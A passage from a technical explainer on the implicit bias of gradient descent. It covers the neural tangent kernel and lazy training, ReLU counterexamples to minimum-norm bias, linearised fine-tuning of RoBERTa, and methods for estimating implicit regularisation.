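Liu and colleagues also tried a second kernel, which describes only the random outputs of an untrained network. Its errors were very close to the tangent kernel's. So a test error that resembles the tangent kernel's is weak evidence that the network trained lazily.

More direct evidence comes from measuring the kernel during training. For two kernel matrices K₁ and K₂ on the same inputs, the kernel distance is

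1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖K‖² = ⟨K, K⟩. It is 0 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, tracked it in LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The kernel changed rapidly for about the first 2,000 steps. After that it kept moving, but its distance from any later reference point rose to a plateau and stayed there, as if it were confined to a narrow cone.

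An earlier study by Fort and others had treated this second phase as lazy. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training normally up to some step, replacing the network with its linearisation there, and continuing to step 10,000. If the second phase were lazy, it would hardly matter when they switched once the phase had begun. But test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports a large advantage over fully lazy training in the second phase. However, Zhou and colleagues also show a case in which the kernel never settled and the two phases did not appear.

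In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the internal features and the final layer's use of them were both improving before the test error fell. The early phase therefore did not look lazy, and grokking no longer looks like a clean switch from lazy to rich training. The alignment between the kernel and the labels rose steadily in some runs but not in others.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) trained a ReLU network on a sample of the text8 language dataset and found that its hidden features can evolve even under settings that count as lazy. Each neuron in a wide network changes little, but these small changes can add up to a significant one. The minimum-norm argument depends on the kernel, so a change in hidden features does not by itself show that the kernel predictor is wrong.

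These experiments used small networks, mostly on image or toy tasks. They show that a network trained from scratch may not end at its kernel's minimum-norm solution, but they do not measure how far the largest language models are from lazy training.

### A single ReLU neuron can miss the shortest solution

Outside the lazy regime there is no general theorem, so researchers have studied small cases. The smallest is a single neuron, σ(wᵀx), trained with squared error. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) show that if σ is strictly increasing and gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution nearest the start, as in linear regression. This is because σ(wᵀx) = y is then equivalent to the linear equation wᵀx = σ⁻¹(y), and each update is still a combination of the inputs.

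The ReLU, max(0, z), is flat for negative z, and this breaks the argument. An example with label 0 requires only wᵀx ≤ 0, and it stops influencing training as soon as that holds. The counterexample has three examples:

- input (3, −1, 0) with label 16
- input (4, 2, 0) with label 18
- input (0, γ, γ) with label 0, for some γ ≥ 0

The first two force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. With γ > 0, the third allows any w₃ up to 1, so the shortest exact fit is (5, −1, 0).

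Starting from zero, the weights first move along (120, 20, 0). This makes w₂ positive, so the neuron wrongly gives a positive output for the third example. Gradient flow corrects this partly by pushing w₃ below zero. Later w₂ falls towards −1, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example, and w₃ stops changing. Its final value is about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

Even for γ = 5, the endpoint is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution, but this difference means that no norm can describe the implicit bias of a ReLU neuron exactly. The same weights fit the data for γ = 1, 2 and 5, yet training ends at different ones. A penalty that depends only on the weights would have to be equally small at all of these endpoints. Rotating or rescaling the data moves the endpoints in the same way, so Vardi and Shamir can extend these equalities to the whole space. Any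 function of the weights that training always minimises must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

An approximate description survives. Let w* be the exact fit nearest the start. For any activation that never decreases, Vardi and Shamir prove that if training converges to an exact fit, the distance it travels is at most twice the distance to w*. The proof rests on the product

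(σ(wᵀx) − σ(w*ᵀx)) (wᵀx − w*ᵀx),

which cannot be negative because σ never decreases. This makes the distance from w to w* shrink or stay the same throughout training. The endpoint is therefore no farther from w* than the start was, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of two. From a zero start, the final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest ones.

Vardi and Shamir reach a similar negative conclusion for a network with one hidden ReLU neuron and a trainable output weight v. The only bias that a function of the weights can express is the balance ‖w‖ = |v|, which gradient flow preserves when training starts from tiny weights. Their result relies on an assumption about two training runs, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

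### Exact results for orthogonal inputs

If all the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, the examples interfere much less. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, study a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in which both layers learn. They prove that gradient flow reaches zero training loss from a small enough start. As the size of the start shrinks to zero, the limit is an exact fit for which the squared length of all the weights, in both layers together, is as small as possible. The theorem assumes:

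- perpendicular inputs of length one, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples
- nonzero labels, with different sums of squares for the positive and negative ones
- starting weights with the same length on both sides of each hidden unit
- at least one unit with positive output weight that is active on every positively labelled example, and one with negative output weight that is active on every negatively labelled example

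A random start almost certainly satisfies the last condition if the network is wide enough. Early in training, the units stay tiny but turn towards a few directions. One group of units then grows until it fits the positive labels, and later a second group grows until it fits the negative labels.

This minimum-norm result in the rich regime differs from the kernel solution. For inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 3 and 4, the minimum-norm weights use only one direction, and the trained function is max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂). The formula at the start of this section, applied to the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network of the same kind with standard normal initial weights and zero initial output, gives a different function that fits the same two labels.

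| New input | Shortest weights over both layers | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 5.49 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.58 |

Both columns describe limits of training to convergence that minimise a Euclidean length. In one it is the length of the weights, and in the other the length of their change from a large random initialisation.

### Nearly orthogonal inputs in high dimensions

Real inputs are not exactly orthogonal, but random inputs in many dimensions nearly are. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, use this near-orthogonality to study the range between the counterexample and the orthogonal case. They train the input weights of one or two ReLU neurons by gradient descent with a finite step size. The labels can take any values whose magnitudes lie between two positive bounds, y_min and y_max.

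For one neuron with a positive output, the best possible weights fit every positive label and give zero for every negative one. With high probability, gradient descent reaches such weights. Positively labelled examples stay active throughout, and negatively labelled ones switch off after the first step and never return. Its distance from the shortest such weights scales as

√(n/‖λ‖₁),

where λ here is the paper's symbol for the list of eigenvalues of the input covariance and ‖λ‖₁ is their sum. More precisely, n in this expression is the number of negatively labelled examples. If there are none, the endpoint is exactly X⁺y.

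The conditions are demanding. The quantity (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² must be at least a large constant times n²(y_max/y_min)², and Σλᵢ/λ_max must be at least a constant times n^1.5·y_max/y_min. For isotropic inputs both quantities equal the number of dimensions, so 1,000 examples need well over a million dimensions even when all labels have the same size. The initial weights must be small and must make the neuron active on every example. The step size must be of order 1/‖λ‖₁ when the loss is summed over the examples rather than averaged.

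Lai and colleagues describe the endpoint as close to the minimum-norm solution. The gap is small in absolute terms, but it does not vanish relative to the length of the minimum-norm solution. That length is about √(n₊/‖λ‖₁) for n₊ positive labels of size 1, so it also shrinks as the dimension grows.

Much of the gap comes from the first step overshooting, as an example with two perpendicular inputs shows. The input (1, 0) has label 1 and (0, 1) has label −1. A positive neuron starts at (0.01, 0.01), and each step closes half of each active example's error. The first step moves w₂ from 0.01 to −0.495. The second example is now inactive, so w₂ stays there while w₁ goes to 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0), so the endpoint misses it by almost half its length. With steps that close only 5% of the error, w₂ ends at about −0.04, and with tiny steps the gap would be far smaller than in the first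 case.

With one positive and one negative neuron, each neuron learns the labels that share its sign, and both show the same kind of gap. For more neurons, Lai and colleagues have results only for initializations where groups of neurons are active on separate examples. With a single neuron, training from a random initialization can fail completely, because a positively labelled example that is inactive at the start can stay inactive forever.

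### Linearised fine-tuning of a language model

The kernel argument is more likely to apply to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, because the starting weights are already good and may need to move only a little. In fine-tuning, f₀ is the pretrained model's output, which is useful information instead of noise. But earlier work had shown that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, so Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² and measure how close the fine-tuned model stays to its linearisation.

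They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a learned product of two thin matrices to some of them. Their theory assumes squared error and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and the AdamW optimiser. They also applied the penalty only where it did not oppose the loss gradient. The tasks in the main comparison were CoLA, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, judging whether a film review is positive.

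| Penalty λ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap to linear model | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap to linear model | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

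The gap is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and the linear model, and the accuracy is that of the fine-tuned network. A stronger penalty always reduced the movement of the weights, but on SST-2 the gap was larger with penalties between 0.1 and 2 than with none. Only penalties of 5 or more reduced it, and the strongest one lowered accuracy on both tasks.

The remaining gap is also not small. At λ = 10 on SST-2, the KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities was 0.43. If that is a per-example average, it is about the same as the divergence between a model that gives an answer 99% probability and one that gives it 62%. These results show that a penalty can push fine-tuning towards the linear regime, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is already in it.

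Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also test whether the kernel can predict how well fine-tuning will go. They compute it before training from only 32 examples and take its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. On Yelp reviews this took 245 seconds, against about 46,000 seconds for fine-tuning. Across CoLA, SST-2, Yelp and IMDb reviews, a lower condition number was associated with higher accuracy.

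That comparison uses four tasks, and the condition number is less informative within a single task. On IMDb, changing which layers and matrices to train moved the condition number from about 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The researchers attribute part of this to the added constant, which they kept fixed although it should depend on the number and type of trained weights.

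### Estimating an implicit penalty from trained weights

If no theorem gives the implicit penalty of a particular network, one can try to measure it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, start from the observation that a penalised solution balances two forces. If trained weights ŵ minimise the training loss L plus some penalty R, then ∇R(ŵ) = −∇L(ŵ). The right-hand side is computable. One proposes a family of penalties, such as (λ/2)‖w‖² with unknown λ, and chooses the member whose gradient best matches it. For this ridge family the estimate is

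λ̂ = −ŵᵀ∇L(ŵ) / ‖ŵ‖².

A companion measure, the share of the squared loss gradient that the fitted penalty accounts for, tells how good the match is.

Early-stopped least squares is a useful test because its implicit penalty is known. The earlier run stopped at t = 10 had exact penalties of 0.000045, 0.058 and 0.095 for the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. If the minimum-norm solution has a coordinate of 1 along each eigenvector, the single estimate λ̂ is 0.017, far from the usual match 1/t = 0.1, and it accounts for only 29% of the squared gradient. The low share is a sign that one number cannot summarise three such different penalties.

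Rudoler and colleagues recovered the full penalty matrix of Ali and colleagues in a problem with ten weights, but they needed the endpoints of runs on ten different datasets. From a single endpoint, they fitted one penalty per weight. These penalties did not match the theoretical matrix, but retraining with them and without early stopping reproduced the original weights. That match is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because ten free penalties can always satisfy ten equations if no weight is zero.

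In deep ReLU networks trained with known penalties on Σ|wᵢ| and ‖w‖², the method recovered intermediate penalty strengths well, but very weak and very strong ones less well. It also compared the path of gradient descent with that of gradient flow and recovered the predicted effect of finite step sizes, which is a bias toward regions where the loss gradient is small.

The answer was not known for dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. Theory for linear models links dropout to a data-dependent ridge penalty. On MNIST, the best single ridge penalty explained only a small part of the gradient. Retraining the networks with that penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce their original test performance.

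Matching gradients at the endpoint can measure the effect of early stopping or dropout, but it cannot show which exact fit a converged run has reached. The loss gradient is zero at every exact fit, so the estimate is λ̂ = 0 for every interpolating solution, including both X⁺y and X⁺y + z₀.

### Checking a particular network

Two measurements help decide whether the kernel formula applies to a given network. The more decisive one compares the kernel predictor with the trained network on new inputs. The kernel predictor is computed from the gradients g(x) at the saved starting weights, for both the training inputs and the new inputs. If the run stopped at time t, the kernel predictor should use (I − exp(−tK/n))K⁻¹ in place of K⁻¹, so that both have had the same amount of training. The comparison should be between individual predictions, because different predictors can have almost the same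 test error.

The kernel matrix has one row for each pair of training example and output. For a ten-class network with 50,000 training examples, it has 500,000 rows and takes about a terabyte in single precision. It is usually easier to train both models on a smaller subset, or to train the linearised network by gradient descent without forming the matrix. Gradient descent also works for cross-entropy, which has no closed-form solution.

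The other measurement is the kernel distance between the start and the end of training. The diagonal network with training input (2, 1) and label 5 shows how the two measurements are related. Its starting kernel is proportional to xᵀx′ for every starting value α, so the kernel prediction for the new input (1, 0) is always 2.

| Starting value α | Trained network's prediction for (1, 0) | Kernel distance on (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
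|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.0000000002 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.29 |

The kernel distance has to include new inputs. On the single training input, the kernel is one positive number, so the distance is zero for every α, even when the network has learned a sparse solution.

A small distance does not prove that the kernel formula holds, because the kernel's large eigenvalues dominate the distance. For example, if a kernel has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and training triples the smaller one without changing the eigenvectors, the distance is only 0.0002, even though K⁻¹ gives the most weight to the direction whose eigenvalue tripled.

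When the two measurements disagree, rescaling the network shows whether it is lazy. The test is to subtract f₀ from the output, multiply the result by 10, divide the step size by 100 and retrain from the same weights. A lazy network will make nearly the same predictions as before, because neither its linearised path nor its endpoint depends on the scale.
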